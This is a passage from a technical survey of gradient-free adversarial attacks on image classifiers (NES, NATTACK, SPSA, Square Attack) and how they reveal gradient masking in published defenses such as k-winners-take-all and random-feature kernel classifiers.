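The log density of the Gaussian is −‖z − x‖²/(2σ²) plus a constant, and its gradient with respect to x is (z − x)/σ². Writing each sample as z = x + σu, where u is standard normal noise, gives

∇J(x) = E[f(x + σu) · u] / σ

The right-hand side contains no derivative of f. The attacker draws noise vectors, runs the model on the noisy images, multiplies each loss by its noise vector and averages the products.

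Used in this form, the estimator is very noisy. The loss f(x + σu) consists of f(x), which is the same for every sample, and a small change caused by the noise. The constant part contributes f(x)·u/σ, which averages to zero over many samples but is large in each one. If f(x) = 1 and σ = 0.001, it adds a random number of typical size 1,000 to the estimate for every color value. Ilyas and colleagues remove it by paired (or antithetic) sampling, which uses each noise vector twice, once as u and once as −u:

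∇J(x) ≈ average over i of uᵢ · [f(x + σuᵢ) − f(x − σuᵢ)] / (2σ)

This is the SPSA formula with Gaussian directions in place of random signs. An earlier version of the work, Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues' *Query-efficient Black-box Adversarial Examples* (2017), describes it as a finite-difference estimate along random Gaussian directions. The attack runs PGD with this estimate in place of the true gradient. With σ = 0.001 and 50 samples per estimate, Ilyas and colleagues made an undefended ImageNet network predict a randomly chosen wrong class for 99.2% of images, using a median of 11,550 queries.

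The word "natural" in the name is not quite accurate here. The original method multiplies the gradient by the inverse of the Gaussian's Fisher information matrix, but attacks on classifiers skip this step, as *AdvFlow* (Dolatabadi, Erfani and Leckie, 2020) explains in a footnote. With σ fixed, the matrix only rescales the gradient and does not change its direction, so skipping this step makes little difference.

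Averaging over a Gaussian gives a smooth function J even when f has jumps, but if σ is small, J keeps almost all the fine structure of f. The margin loss from the SPSA example, m(t) = 0.3 − t + 0.05 sin(200t), has a misleading derivative of +9 at t = 0. The Gaussian average shrinks the ripple by a factor of exp(−(200σ)²/2). At σ = 0.001 the slope of the averaged loss is still +8.8, and at σ = 0.01 it is +0.4, which still has the wrong sign. At σ = 0.02 it is −1.0, the slope of the underlying trend. At the two smaller values of σ, more samples would only give a more precise estimate of the wrong slope.

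### How NATTACK differs

Li and colleagues search for a whole distribution of allowed images with a low average loss, so that a random draw from it is likely to be an adversarial example. They keep σ fixed and adjust only the mean μ, which has 3,072 entries for a CIFAR-10 image. One iteration goes as follows:

1. Draw 300 vectors of standard normal noise u₁, …, u₃₀₀ and form zᵢ = μ + σuᵢ.
2. Convert each zᵢ into an image with ½(tanh(zᵢ) + 1), which maps any number to a pixel value between 0 and 1.
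3. Clip the image so that no color value differs from the original by more than ε.
4. Run the model on the clipped image and compute the loss fᵢ, which is the margin loss with negative values set to zero.
5. Standardize the 300 losses by subtracting their mean and dividing by their standard deviation. Call the results f̂ᵢ.
6. Update the mean: μ ← μ − η/(300σ) · Σᵢ f̂ᵢuᵢ

After the last iteration, the attacker draws images from the distribution until one fools the model. For ImageNet, NATTACK draws its noise at 32 × 32 resolution and enlarges it to the image's size. This reduces the number of values to optimize from 268,203 to 3,072.

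Step 6 is the NES estimator with standardized losses. Subtracting the batch mean removes the part of the loss that all samples share, as paired sampling does. Dividing by the standard deviation keeps step lengths similar whether the losses vary by 0.01 or by 10, much as Adam does for SPSA. Li and colleagues found that the attack then converged well with a constant learning rate.

The clipping in step 3 is a bigger change. The older attack estimates a gradient first and projects afterwards, so it may measure the loss on images outside the allowed region. NATTACK treats the clipping as part of the function it evaluates, so every query uses an allowed image. The mean itself has no limit, so it can move far beyond the clipping limit for some color value. Nearly every sample then gets the same clipped value there, and that color value stops adding noise to the loss.

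Li and colleagues ran NATTACK with σ² = 0.01 and η = 0.008 for up to 600 iterations of 300 queries each, or 180,000 queries per image. With these settings, it defeated most of the defenses and succeeded on about 90% of images against the others. For the remaining images, they adjusted the learning rate and the number of samples, so 180,000 queries was the standard budget and not a strict limit. They also tuned the batch size and bandwidth of NES, but they describe no further tuning for the images on which it failed.

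### The thirteen defenses

The table gives success rates in percent, counting only images the model originally classified correctly. The white-box attacks are mostly those of Athalye and colleagues, including BPDA. A dash means Li and colleagues report no result.

| Defense | White-box | NES | NATTACK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel deflection (replaces random pixels with nearby ones) | 97.0 | 8.5 | 100 |
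| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training | 76.1 | 42.3 | 91.2 |
| Random resizing and padding | 100 | 45.9 | 96.5 |
| Adversarial training with a generative network | 48.9 | 53.7 | 98.3 |
| Input transformations | 100 | 66.5 | 100 |
| Cascade adversarial training | 85.0 | 68.4 | 97.7 |
| Local intrinsic dimensionality | 95.0 | 95.7 | 100 |
| Stochastic activation pruning (drops random neurons) | 100 | 96.2 | 100 |
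| Thermometer encoding | 100 | 96.5 | 100 |
| Adversarial training | 46.9 | 40.3 | 47.9 |
| Adversarially trained Bayesian network | 48.3 | – | 75.3 |
| Random self-ensemble (adds noise and combines predictions) | – | – | 100 |
| Guided denoiser | 100 | – | 95.5 |

Li and colleagues tested each defense under its original test conditions. Most tests used ε = 0.031 (about 8/255), but those for pixel deflection and cascade adversarial training used only 0.015, and those for the input transformations limited the overall (ℓ2) size of the change. The first six rows are the defenses on which NES succeeded for less than 70% of images and NATTACK for more than 90%.

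The comparison between NATTACK and the white-box attacks matters more for checking a first-order evaluation. The gap is largest on the defense that trains on adversarial examples produced by a generative network. Its accuracy was 90.9% on unperturbed images, about 46% under the white-box attack, and less than 2% under NATTACK. The white-box result would make the defense seem about as robust as ordinary adversarial training, which is a large overestimate. Gradient masking or a poorly tuned white-box attack could explain the gap, and Li and colleagues do not investigate which it was. If it was masking, it came from training rather than from a component that blocks the gradient, because the generative network is used only in training. On the Bayesian network, which randomizes its weights, accuracy was 41% under the white-box attack and 20% under NATTACK.

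The white-box attacks did slightly better than NATTACK against random resizing and the guided denoiser, both of which gradient-based attacks had already broken in 2018. They were also much faster on ImageNet. Against random resizing, BPDA needed 3.5 seconds per successfully attacked image and NATTACK needed 71, or 48 when a separately trained network supplied a good starting mean. Some hard ImageNet images took about an hour. The times were similar on CIFAR-10, where BPDA took 33 seconds and NATTACK took 29 against stochastic activation pruning.

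Some of NATTACK's successes against randomized defenses may be less reliable than they appear in the table. In the published procedure, the attack stops at the first image that the model misclassifies, without the repeated runs that Athalye and colleagues had required. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2019) reports that the random self-ensemble is "quite resistant" to score-based attacks, NES and SPSA in particular, whereas Li and colleagues had reported 100% success.

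### Did non-smooth networks defeat NES?

Li and colleagues suggest that NES probably did worse because some defended networks are not smooth, which makes its gradient estimates unstable. They argue that their own objective is smooth and does not require the network's gradient. Several of their results do not fit this explanation well.

Thermometer encoding is a step function, and so far from smooth, yet NES succeeded against it on 96.5% of images. ZOO, which takes finite differences for one color value at a time, succeeded on none. If jumps in the loss were the main problem for NES on the other defenses, ZOO should have done badly there too, but it did better than NES against cascade adversarial training (96.1% to 68.4%) and adversarial training with a generative network (76.4% to 53.7%). The theoretical contrast between NES and NATTACK is also weaker than it sounds, since both follow the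 gradient of a smoothed loss and differ in which images enter the average.

Li and colleagues also converted the NES attack into NATTACK one change at a time, on two defenses. The table shows the success rate after each change.

| Attack | Thermometer encoding with adversarial training | Stochastic activation pruning |
|---|---|---|
| NES | 42.3% | 96.2% |
| + projection inside the loss | 54.7% | 97.7% |
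| + tanh change of variables | 83.3% | 98.9% |
| + standardized losses | 90.9% | 100% |
| NATTACK | 91.2% | 100% |

On thermometer encoding with adversarial training, the change of variables adds the most, 28.6 points. It uses tanh, which is smooth and so cannot remove jumps from the loss. This result suggests that the parameterization of the search matters more than smoothness, although the order of the changes may affect how much each appears to contribute, and two defenses are a small sample.

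The change of variables affects the size of the noise. NATTACK's σ of 0.1 applies before the tanh. For a mid-gray pixel, it corresponds to a standard deviation of about 0.05 in the image, or 13 intensity levels, so in the first iteration more than half of such pixels exceed the 8-level limit and are clipped to it. For a pixel at 0.95, close to white, the standard deviation is only about 0.01. NATTACK therefore compares images spread across most of the allowed region. The σ of 0.001 that Ilyas and colleagues used on undefended networks is a quarter of an intensity level. Li and colleagues tuned σ for the NES attack but do not report the value they chose, so their results don't show how much of the gap comes from the difference in σ.

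The two attacks also use their estimates differently. The NES attack keeps only the sign, so a color value whose estimate is pure noise moves as far as one with a clear slope. NATTACK keeps the magnitudes, and random errors can partly cancel over hundreds of small updates. The ablation does not measure the effect of this difference separately.

Randomness in the defense is another possible explanation, and the one *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* gives for the failure of NES and SPSA on the random self-ensemble. Each query to a randomized model uses a new random draw, so the two losses in a pair would differ even if the images were the same. The estimator divides this difference by 2σ. If the randomness alone shifts the margin loss by about 0.1, then at σ = 0.001 the error in each estimated slope is about 70. Pixel deflection and random resizing, two of the defenses on which NES did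 worst, are random, but so is stochastic activation pruning, on which NES reached 96.2%. The amount of randomness presumably matters, along with the bandwidth, and neither explanation accounts for every row of the table.

### How adversarial training fared

Ordinary adversarial training held up best. NATTACK succeeded on 47.9% of images and the white-box attack on 46.9%, reducing the model's accuracy from 87.3% to about 45% and 46%, respectively. The test used 1,000 images, so the one-point difference is within the sampling error. An attack that never used the gradient performed about as well as one that relied on it, which was good evidence at the time that gradient-based evaluations of this model were not badly wrong. The NES attack's 40.3% success rate would have been weaker evidence on its own, because an evaluator could not have told whether the lower rate came from the model's robustness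 or the attack's weakness.

Combining adversarial training with another defense was often worse than using adversarial training alone. Thermometer encoding with adversarial training kept only about 8% accuracy under NATTACK at the same ε. Cascade adversarial training kept about 2%, even at half the usual ε. It trains one model partly on single-step adversarial examples, then trains a second on single-step examples plus iterative examples made for the first model. Training on single-step attacks is known to cause gradient masking.

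Later work confirmed the ranking. Dolatabadi and colleagues ran NATTACK on CIFAR-10 against three newer forms of adversarial training. With at most 10,000 queries per image, it succeeded on 37% to 39% of images, compared with 100% on an undefended network. Their own attack, AdvFlow, which starts from a generative model of ordinary images, succeeded on 40% to 41%. Li and colleagues allowed a far larger budget, so these rates are weak evidence of the robust accuracy that a longer attack would leave.

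### k-winners-take-all

Most of the thirteen defenses interfere with gradients as a side effect. Xiao, Zhong and Zheng (2019), in *Enhancing Adversarial Defense by k-Winners-Take-All*, did so on purpose. They wanted a network whose adversarial examples are hard to find, even though they still exist. Their method replaces the usual activation function with one that keeps the k largest outputs of a layer and sets all others to zero:

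φₖ(y)ⱼ = yⱼ if yⱼ is among the k largest entries of y, and 0 otherwise

Suppose a layer produces the outputs (3.0, 1.20, 1.19, −0.5) and k = 2. The activation passes on (3.0, 1.20, 0, 0). If a tiny change to the image raises the third output by 0.02, the activation passes on (3.0, 0, 1.21, 0). The next layer then receives input from the third neuron instead of the second, through different weights, so its output jumps. The network is a linear function of the image while the set of winners in every layer stays the same, but Xiao and colleagues show that in wide layers even a small movement usually changes that set. The gradient therefore describes only the tiny region around the current image. Xiao and colleagues knew of no smooth substitute that would make BPDA work, and expected the errors of any substitute to build up from layer to layer.

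In Xiao and colleagues' strongest configuration, each layer keeps 10% of its outputs. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 0.031, an ordinarily trained network with this configuration kept 13.1% accuracy under their best gradient-based attack, while the same architecture with the standard activation kept none. With adversarial training, the figures were 50.7% and 43.6%. They also looked for a known symptom of masking, a black-box attack that beats the white-box attacks, and did not find it. Their transfer attack left the ordinarily trained network with 62.6% accuracy. But all their black-box tests were transfer attacks, so none queried the defended network itself.

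In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr and colleagues criticize this omission in particular. They point out that transfer attacks usually succeed less than half of the time, so these attacks cannot disprove a claimed accuracy below about 50%. Li and colleagues had similarly found that most adversarial examples for one defended network failed against the others.

Tramèr and colleagues first ran PGD on the k-winners-take-all networks for 400 steps instead of the original 40. The loss fluctuated heavily, and the attack seemed to find adversarial examples only by chance. They then plotted the margin for changes of up to 0.1% of the pixel range along a random direction and found plateaus separated by jumps. They concluded that an attack should estimate the slope over a larger region. Their final attack ran for 100 steps, each averaging over 20,000 Gaussian perturbations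 with a standard deviation of 8/255, equal to ε. It used about two million model evaluations per image and reduced accuracy to 0% for the ordinarily trained network and 0.16% for the adversarially trained one.

It is not entirely clear whether this attack was gradient-free. The text proposes estimating gradients from finite differences and refers to a black-box attack, but the printed formula averages backpropagated gradients at the perturbed images. *Beware the Black-Box* (2020) goes by the formula, describing the attack as PGD with an averaging technique, and says that the idea of querying the network remained untested.

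Averaging gradients and taking finite differences can give different results when a loss has jumps. If a loss rises with slope 1 along plateaus 0.001 wide and drops by 0.003 at the end of each, its overall slope is −2, but its derivative is +1 on every plateau, so averaging the derivative over any number of points still gives +1. Subtracting the loss at two points 0.03 apart gives about −2, because the difference includes the drops. This makes finite differences the more plausible reading, and the formula also divides by the standard deviation, as an estimator that uses loss values would. This evidence is not conclusive, since the slopes on a real network's plateaus might still carry some information about the overall trend. If the attack did average gradients, it was a first-order attack, and the defense was broken without a gradient-free one.

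Under either reading, k-winners-take-all removed nearly all the benefit of adversarial training. If the network's discontinuities prevent the attack used in training from finding strong adversarial examples, the model never learns to resist them.

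## Adversarially trained networks and kernel machines, where SPSA usually finds less than PGD

Adversarial training puts no component in front of the network that could block the gradient, but the network might still learn to mask its gradients, as networks trained on single-step attacks sometimes do. Uesato and colleagues (2018) used SPSA to look for such masking in a network trained on PGD examples. Yadav, Ghosh and colleagues made the same check on kernel machines, an older family of classifiers, in *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines* (2026). SPSA broke fewer images than PGD in the first study, and on all but one type of model in the second. This can mean that PGD had already broken nearly every image that could be broken, or that SPSA was too weak to find more. The first study gives much better grounds than the second for ruling out a weak SPSA attack.

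### An adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network

Uesato and colleagues did not expect to find gradient masking in this adversarially trained network. At ε = 8/255, its accuracy was 47% under PGD and 51% under SPSA. Both attacks lowered the same margin loss, used Adam and started from random points, so they differed mainly in how they obtained gradients.

SPSA succeeded where PGD had failed on only 2 of the 1,000 images tested (0.2%). The approximate counts below are calculated from the published percentages. Broken images include those the network misclassified without any attack.

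| | SPSA breaks the image | SPSA fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD breaks the image | 488 | 42 | 530 |
| PGD fails | 2 | 468 | 470 |
| Total | 490 | 510 | 1,000 |

Using whichever of PGD and SPSA works better on each image lowers robust accuracy from 47% under PGD alone to about 46.8%. The network's obscurity to PGD is therefore at least 0.2 percentage points, which is negligible compared with the 65 points for PixelDefend.

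These counts don't show how close each attack came on the 468 images that neither could break, so Uesato and colleagues also plotted the final margin loss that SPSA reached on each image against the one PGD reached. Most points lay close to the diagonal, and SPSA ended with a much lower margin on only a few images. If masking had regularly stopped PGD early, SPSA should often have ended lower. Both attacks could have stopped at the same poor result, but they would have had to do so on hundreds of images.

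Uesato and colleagues call this evidence "far from conclusive". They add it to the finding that restarts of PGD end at similar losses, and to a 2017 result by Carlini, Katz, Barrett and Dill that PGD is close to optimal on small networks. With the same settings, their SPSA attack had reduced PixelDefend's accuracy on CIFAR-10 to about 10%, so it could find adversarial examples that gradient-based attacks missed.

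They also point out that adversarial training would not be viable for a non-differentiable model. Training needs new adversarial examples for every batch of images, and gradient-free attacks are orders of magnitude less efficient at producing them.

### How accurate the estimated gradient is

Suppose the loss is linear near the current image, with gradient g and D inputs. The difference quotient along a random-sign direction v is then exactly v·g, and SPSA's estimate from that direction is v(v·g). Since vⱼ² = 1, entry j of the estimate is

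ĝⱼ = vⱼ · (v₁g₁ + … + v_D g_D) = gⱼ + Σ over k ≠ j of vⱼvₖgₖ

The first term is the correct value and the sum is the error. Each product vⱼvₖ is +1 or −1 with equal probability, so the error averages to zero. The products for different k are uncorrelated, so the variance of the error is the sum of gₖ² over all k other than j, or ‖g‖² − gⱼ². Adding this up over all D entries gives D‖g‖² − ‖g‖² = (D − 1)‖g‖². Averaging n independent directions divides it by n:

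E‖ĝ − g‖² = ((D − 1)/n) · ‖g‖²

The earlier two-pixel example agrees with this. Its gradient was (3, −1), with a squared length of 10, so for D = 2 and n = 1 the expected squared error is also 10. The estimate (2, 2) is off by (−1, 3), whose squared length is 10.

The cosine of the angle between the estimate and the true gradient is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular. On average, the part of the estimate that lies along g has the correct length, ‖g‖. The error lengthens the estimate without helping, and its expected squared length is ‖g‖²(1 + (D − 1)/n). The cosine is therefore about

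cos(ĝ, g) ≈ 1/√(1 + (D − 1)/n)

| Images | Inputs D | Directions n | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 8,192 | 0.85 |
| ImageNet at 224 × 224 | 150,528 | 8,192 | 0.23 |
| ImageNet at 224 × 224 | 150,528 | 256 | 0.04 |

When n is much smaller than D, the cosine is close to √(n/D), so doubling it takes four times as many queries.

The formula covers only the noise from using a limited number of directions, not the effect of the step size on a loss with ripples.

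### Why poorly aligned steps can still succeed

An attack can succeed even with a low cosine. Uesato and colleagues reduced an undefended ImageNet network's accuracy from 75% to 0% with 8,192 directions (a cosine of 0.23) and to 29% with 256 directions (a cosine of 0.04).

One reason is that the errors of different steps are independent and partly cancel. If the gradient stayed the same from step to step, the sum of T estimates from n directions each would be as accurate as a single estimate from nT directions. On ImageNet with n = 8,192, the cosine between the combined movement and the gradient would rise from 0.23 after one step to 0.59 after ten and 0.92 after a hundred. With n = 256, it would reach 0.58 after 300 steps. These values are optimistic because the gradient changes as the image moves and projection discards some of the movement. The same cancellation occurs when Adam averages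 past gradients.

The other reason is that even a weak attack can succeed on an undefended network. Suppose the correct class leads by a margin of 4, and the best change within ε would lower that margin by 20. An attack that achieves a quarter of that lowers it by 5 and succeeds. On an adversarially trained network, the best change might lower the same margin by only 5, so an attack that achieves less than 80% of that fails.

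SPSA should therefore break undefended networks completely but do worse than PGD on robust ones, even without masking. The 4-point gap on CIFAR-10 fits this, as does the 8-point gap that Zoran and colleagues measured on an adversarially trained ImageNet model, where 4,096 samples would give a cosine of only about 0.16 at the usual image size. But if we expect SPSA to do worse than PGD on a robust model anyway, that result is weak evidence that the model is free of masking.

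### Kernel machines

A kernel machine classifies an image by comparing it with every training image. For training images x₁, …, xₙ, its scores are

f(x) = Σᵢ αᵢ K(x, xᵢ)

where the kernel K measures similarity and training sets the weights αᵢ, one for each class. Yadav and colleagues mainly used two kernels:

Gaussian: K(x, z) = exp(−‖x − z‖²/(2σ²))

Laplacian: K(x, z) = exp(−‖x − z‖/σ)

The Gaussian and Laplacian kernels both equal 1 when the images are identical and fall toward 0 as the distance between them grows, at a rate set by the length scale σ. At zero distance, the Gaussian has a rounded peak and the Laplacian has a sharp one. Kernel ridge regression, kernel logistic regression and kernel support vector machines (SVMs) all have this form and differ in the loss they minimize during training.

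Yadav and colleagues report that kernel machines lose accuracy more slowly than ordinarily trained neural networks as ε grows, and sometimes more slowly than adversarially trained ones. One of their datasets, KMNIST, consists of 28 × 28 grayscale images of handwritten characters from classical Japanese texts. On KMNIST at ε = 40/255, a Gaussian kernel logistic regression with no adversarial training kept 73.4% accuracy under gradient-based attacks, while an adversarially trained LeNet, a small convolutional network, kept 28.0%.

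Gradient masking would be an obvious explanation for such a result, so they repeated the evaluation with SPSA. The table shows their results on KMNIST at ε = 20/255.

| Model | Accuracy without attack | Under PGD | Under SPSA | SPSA minus PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laplacian kernel ridge regression | 92.62% | 69.53% | 83.35% | +13.82 |
| Laplacian SVM | 90.54% | 60.43% | 83.66% | +23.23 |
| Gaussian SVM | 93.14% | 49.51% | 83.44% | +33.93 |
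| Laplacian kernel logistic regression | 92.26% | 62.61% | 76.55% | +13.94 |
| Gaussian kernel logistic regression, adversarially trained | 88.40% | 82.40% | 85.24% | +2.84 |
| Laplacian random feature classifier | 89.43% | 81.08% | 8.55% | −72.53 |

SPSA was also weaker than PGD on the neural networks tested and on recursive feature machines, which are kernel machines that learn how much weight to give each combination of pixels. The Laplacian random feature classifier was the only exception.

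### The masked classifier

A kernel machine is slow because it compares each new image with the whole training set. A random feature classifier avoids this by approximating the kernel with many random waves, 50,000 in this model. Each wave rises and falls as the image changes along a random direction. The product of a wave's values at two images, averaged over many waves, is close to the kernel's value for that pair. A linear classifier that takes the waves' values as input therefore behaves much like the kernel machine.

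Reproducing the sharp point of the Laplacian kernel takes waves of very high frequency. The frequencies are drawn from a Cauchy distribution, whose heavy tails regularly produce extremely large values. The slope of cos(wt) can be as large as w, so a few waves with enormous frequencies can dominate the gradient while having little effect on the score. Yadav and colleagues attribute the masking to these heavy tails, and note that the Gaussian version also draws some large frequencies but PGD can recover from the bad gradients over several steps. On Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of small clothing images, the Gaussian version kept 42.91% accuracy under PGD and 49.19% under SPSA at ε = 8/255.

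SPSA limits the influence of the fastest waves because it estimates the slope from two values a fixed distance apart. The attack used a step of 0.001 for every ε from 1/255 upward. Two values of a wave between −1 and 1 differ by at most 2, so dividing their difference by twice the step gives an estimate of at most 1,000 at any frequency. At a frequency of one million, the true slope can be a thousand times that limit.

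The gap is visible even at small perturbations:

| ε | Under PGD | Under SPSA |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1/255 | 88.46% | 87.57% |
| 1/255 | 87.22% | 77.11% |
| 4/255 | 85.84% | 56.25% |
| 8/255 | 84.62% | 30.12% |
| 20/255 | 81.08% | 8.55% |
| 55/255 | 59.37% | 8.04% |

At 8/255, PGD overestimates the robust accuracy by at least 54.5 percentage points. With PGD alone, this classifier would seem more robust than the exact Laplacian machines it approximates. The PGD results were suspicious in themselves, because PGD still left 59% accuracy at 55/255 but reduced an ordinarily trained LeNet to 0.07%.

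The masking appeared whether Yadav and colleagues trained the classifier with squared error or cross-entropy. They acknowledge they have not fully explained it, but the adversarial examples SPSA found are valid whatever the cause.

### Does a weaker SPSA result rule out masking?

Yadav and colleagues conclude from SPSA's weaker results that the other models do not mask gradients. This inference is much less secure because their SPSA attack was very small.

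They report using 16 samples for each gradient estimate, or 32 for kernel logistic regression. Their formula averages over perturbation vectors and evaluates the loss on both sides of each one, so a sample is most likely one direction and requires two queries. For 784 pixels, the cosine between the estimate and the true gradient is about 0.14 with 16 directions and 0.20 with 32. If they counted queries instead, 16 samples would mean eight directions and a cosine of 0.10. Uesato and colleagues used 512 times as many directions on images with about four times as many inputs.

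The KMNIST results also suggest that SPSA could not measure robustness well. Laplacian ridge regression, the Laplacian SVM and the Gaussian SVM all kept between 83% and 84% accuracy under SPSA at 20/255. Under PGD they kept 70%, 60% and 50%. An evaluator with only the SPSA results would have thought the three models equally robust.

For the Gaussian SVM, PGD lowered accuracy by 43.6 percentage points and SPSA by 9.7, so SPSA broke at most 22% as many images as PGD did. On a model with masked gradients, PGD might lower accuracy by only 15 points when a good attack would lower it by 43.6. If SPSA still lowered it by 9.7 points, SPSA would again look weaker than PGD, and the same reasoning would lead to the wrong conclusion that the gradients weren't masked. The comparison could only have revealed masking that reduced PGD's effect to less than 9.7 points.

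Two other settings could have made SPSA fail along with PGD. SPSA's step of 0.001 is a quarter of an intensity level and a tenth of the step Uesato and colleagues chose. If ripples in the loss somewhat wider than that gave PGD a poor search direction, they would give SPSA one too. Yadav and colleagues also used the cross-entropy loss for every attack. If very large logits make that loss round to zero, both of the losses SPSA compares are zero, and so is its gradient estimate.

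There are still good reasons to think that most of these models do not mask their gradients. The same small SPSA attack exposed masking in the Laplacian random feature classifier, so it can detect severe masking on this kind of data. The exact kernel machines don't contain the random high-frequency waves that caused that masking, and Yadav and colleagues expect their losses to be smooth enough for first-order attacks to work well. But they also list as a limitation that attacks tuned for neural networks may overestimate the robustness of kernel machines. The evidence against masking in the exact machines therefore comes more from their structure than from the SPSA results.

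An evaluator could learn more from even a weak attack by comparing the results image by image. Suppose PGD misses 20 breakable images out of 1,000, and SPSA has a 22% chance of breaking each of them. SPSA would break about four of them on average, and the chance that it would break none is 0.78²⁰, or less than 1%. The missed images may be harder for SPSA than the average image, which would make this calculation too optimistic.

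### Testing the attack on planted examples

Uesato and colleagues argue that an attack's result matters only to the extent that the attack would have found adversarial examples if they existed. They had PGD and transfer attacks in mind, but the requirement also applies to SPSA when an evaluator uses it as a check. Carlini and colleagues recommend trying the attack on a model already known to be weak, but this test is easy to pass. An attack with badly aligned steps can succeed on a weak model and still miss most of a robust model's adversarial examples.

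Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, propose a harder test, in which the evaluator plants an adversarial example for the attack to find. It works on one image at a time:

1. Keep every layer of the defended network except the last, and freeze their weights.
2. Draw random points in the allowed region around the image and label them, along with the image itself, as class A.
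3. Choose at least one other point at the edge of the allowed region and label it as class B.
4. Train a new final layer to separate the two classes.
5. Run the attack on this modified network, starting from the original image and with the same ε.

If the new layer separates the points correctly, the modified network assigns the original image to class A and at least one allowed image to class B, so an adversarial example exists. A competent attack should find one for nearly every image. If an attack often fails to do so, its failure on the original network is little evidence that the network is robust. The earlier layers are unchanged, so any masking they cause will usually affect the test too.

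Zimmermann and colleagues applied the test to thirteen published defenses. The original evaluations of eleven of the defenses failed it, while stronger attacks that broke those defenses passed.

The same test could settle much of the uncertainty about SPSA. If SPSA with 16 directions found only a fifth of the planted examples, the evaluator would know that its failure to find anything new on the original model meant little, and could increase the number of directions until the attack passed. If SPSA passed and PGD failed, that would point to masking even before any attack on the original model. The test suits a random feature classifier particularly well because the evaluator would only have to retrain the linear layer on top of its fixed features.

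An attack can pass this test and still miss real adversarial examples, because the planted example can be easier to find. If random sampling also finds it, the test does not measure how well the attack searches. The test also replaces the original final layer, so it cannot detect masking caused by that layer, such as masking from very large logits.

### Query attacks on recent robust models

Other gradient-free attacks also find far less on robust models. *RobustBlack* (Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) tested black-box attacks on ImageNet models from the RobustBench leaderboard, using 5,000 images and ε = 4/255. It did not include SPSA or NES. Its two purely query-based attacks were Square Attack and SignFlip, a hard-label attack. For comparison, it reports results for AutoAttack, a set of four attacks that Croce and Hein assembled as a standard evaluation.

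The table shows success rates. The first three models had standard adversarial training. The other four are larger and also used extensive data augmentation and pretraining.

| Model | AutoAttack | Square Attack | SignFlip |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 50.53% | 20.58% | 4.60% |
| ResNet-50 | 43.84% | 16.05% | 4.29% |
| WideResNet-50-2 | 42.87% | 15.09% | 3.79% |
| ConvNeXt-B | 28.01% | 8.90% | 1.63% |
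| Swin-B | 27.14% | 8.71% | 1.28% |
| ConvNeXt-L | 25.95% | 8.56% | 1.42% |
| Swin-L | 25.98% | 8.65% | 1.65% |

Square Attack's success rate was between 32% and 41% of AutoAttack's on all seven models, and SignFlip's was below 11%. An evaluator who had only these query attacks would greatly overestimate the models' robustness. Comparisons between models were more reliable, since Square Attack, like AutoAttack, succeeded more often on the three models with standard adversarial training than on the four stronger ones.

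These results cannot show whether any of the models masks its gradients. AutoAttack includes Square Attack, so its successes include any images on which only Square Attack succeeded. Identifying those images would require the result of each component attack on each image.

Larger query budgets did little for attacks that combined queries with substitute models. Djilani and colleagues quadrupled the budgets of two such attacks, BASES and TREMBA, and both still did far worse on the adversarially trained ResNet-50 than on an undefended one. Better substitutes helped more. BASES builds its adversarial examples on a set of substitute models and uses the target's outputs to adjust how much weight each one gets. Adding robust models to a set of ordinary substitutes raised its success rate against Swin-L from 1.26% to 12.55%, which is higher than Square Attack's. One of the added models was Swin-B,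 a smaller network that the researchers behind Swin-L had trained with the same kind of defense, so the improvement would probably be smaller without a substitute so similar to the target.

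## Square Attack on MNIST models and logit pairing

Square Attack has done better than PGD on several MNIST models, sometimes by a wide margin. *Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019) introduced the attack and tested it on a network that kept 36.0% accuracy after 100 restarts of PGD. A single run of Square Attack reduced its accuracy to 2.4%. Three other gradient-free attacks did much worse on that network, and one left accuracy at almost 95%. On the robust ImageNet models in *RobustBlack*, however, Square Attack broke fewer than half as many images as AutoAttack.

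### The ℓ∞ attack step by step

SPSA and NES use many queries to estimate a gradient before they move the image at all. Square Attack never estimates a gradient. It is a random search, which proposes a change, runs the model once, and keeps the change only if it helps. For an image of w × w pixels and a limit of ε on the change to each color value, the attack works as follows:

1. Cover the image with vertical stripes one pixel wide. For each stripe and each color channel, add +ε or −ε at random.
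2. Look up the current side length h in a fixed schedule.
3. Choose a random position for a square of h × h pixels.
4. Draw one random sign for each color channel, and shift that channel by +2ε or −2ε across the whole square.
5. Clip every color value so that it stays within ε of the original and within the valid range.
6. Run the model on the new image. If the margin loss is lower than the lowest so far, keep the new image. Otherwise discard it.
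7. Stop if the margin loss is negative or the queries have run out. Otherwise go back to step 2.

The shift in step 4 is twice the limit so that one step can move a value from one end of its allowed range to the other. Suppose ε is 8 intensity levels and a red value that was originally 100 is now 108. A shift of −16 takes it to 92, while a shift of +16 takes it to 124, which is clipped back to 108. After every step, each value is therefore exactly ε above or below its original, except where that would leave the valid range. Andriushchenko and colleagues chose this design because successful ℓ∞ perturbations usually have this form.

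These long moves also make the attack less sensitive to fine structure in the loss. On MNIST, with ε = 0.3, a changed pixel moves by up to 0.6. In the earlier example, m(t) = 0.3 − t + 0.05 sin(200t), a move of 0.6 changes the loss by 0.6 through the trend and by at most 0.1 through the ripple, so the attack always ranks the two points correctly. With ε = 8/255, the move is only about 0.063, and the ripple could reverse the ranking.

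The schedule starts with large squares and ends with small ones. Its one free parameter is the initial value of p, the fraction of the image that a square covers. The side length is the positive whole number closest to √(p·w²). With a limit of 10,000 queries, the attack halves p after 10, 50, 200, 1,000, 2,000, 4,000, 6,000 and 8,000 iterations, and it scales this schedule for other limits. The table gives the side lengths for a 32 × 32 image and an initial p of 0.05.

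| Iterations | p | √(p·32²) | Side length |
|---|---|---|---|
| up to 10 | 0.05 | 7.16 | 7 |
| 11–50 | 0.025 | 5.06 | 5 |
| 51–200 | 0.0125 | 3.58 | 4 |
| 201–1,000 | 0.00625 | 2.53 | 3 |
| 1,001–2,000 | 0.003125 | 1.79 | 2 |
| from 2,001 | 0.0016 or less | 1.26 or less | 1 |

On an image this small, the attack changes single pixels for the last 8,000 of its 10,000 iterations. Larger squares matter mainly at the beginning, when a few queries can change large parts of the image.

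### Why squares suit convolutional networks

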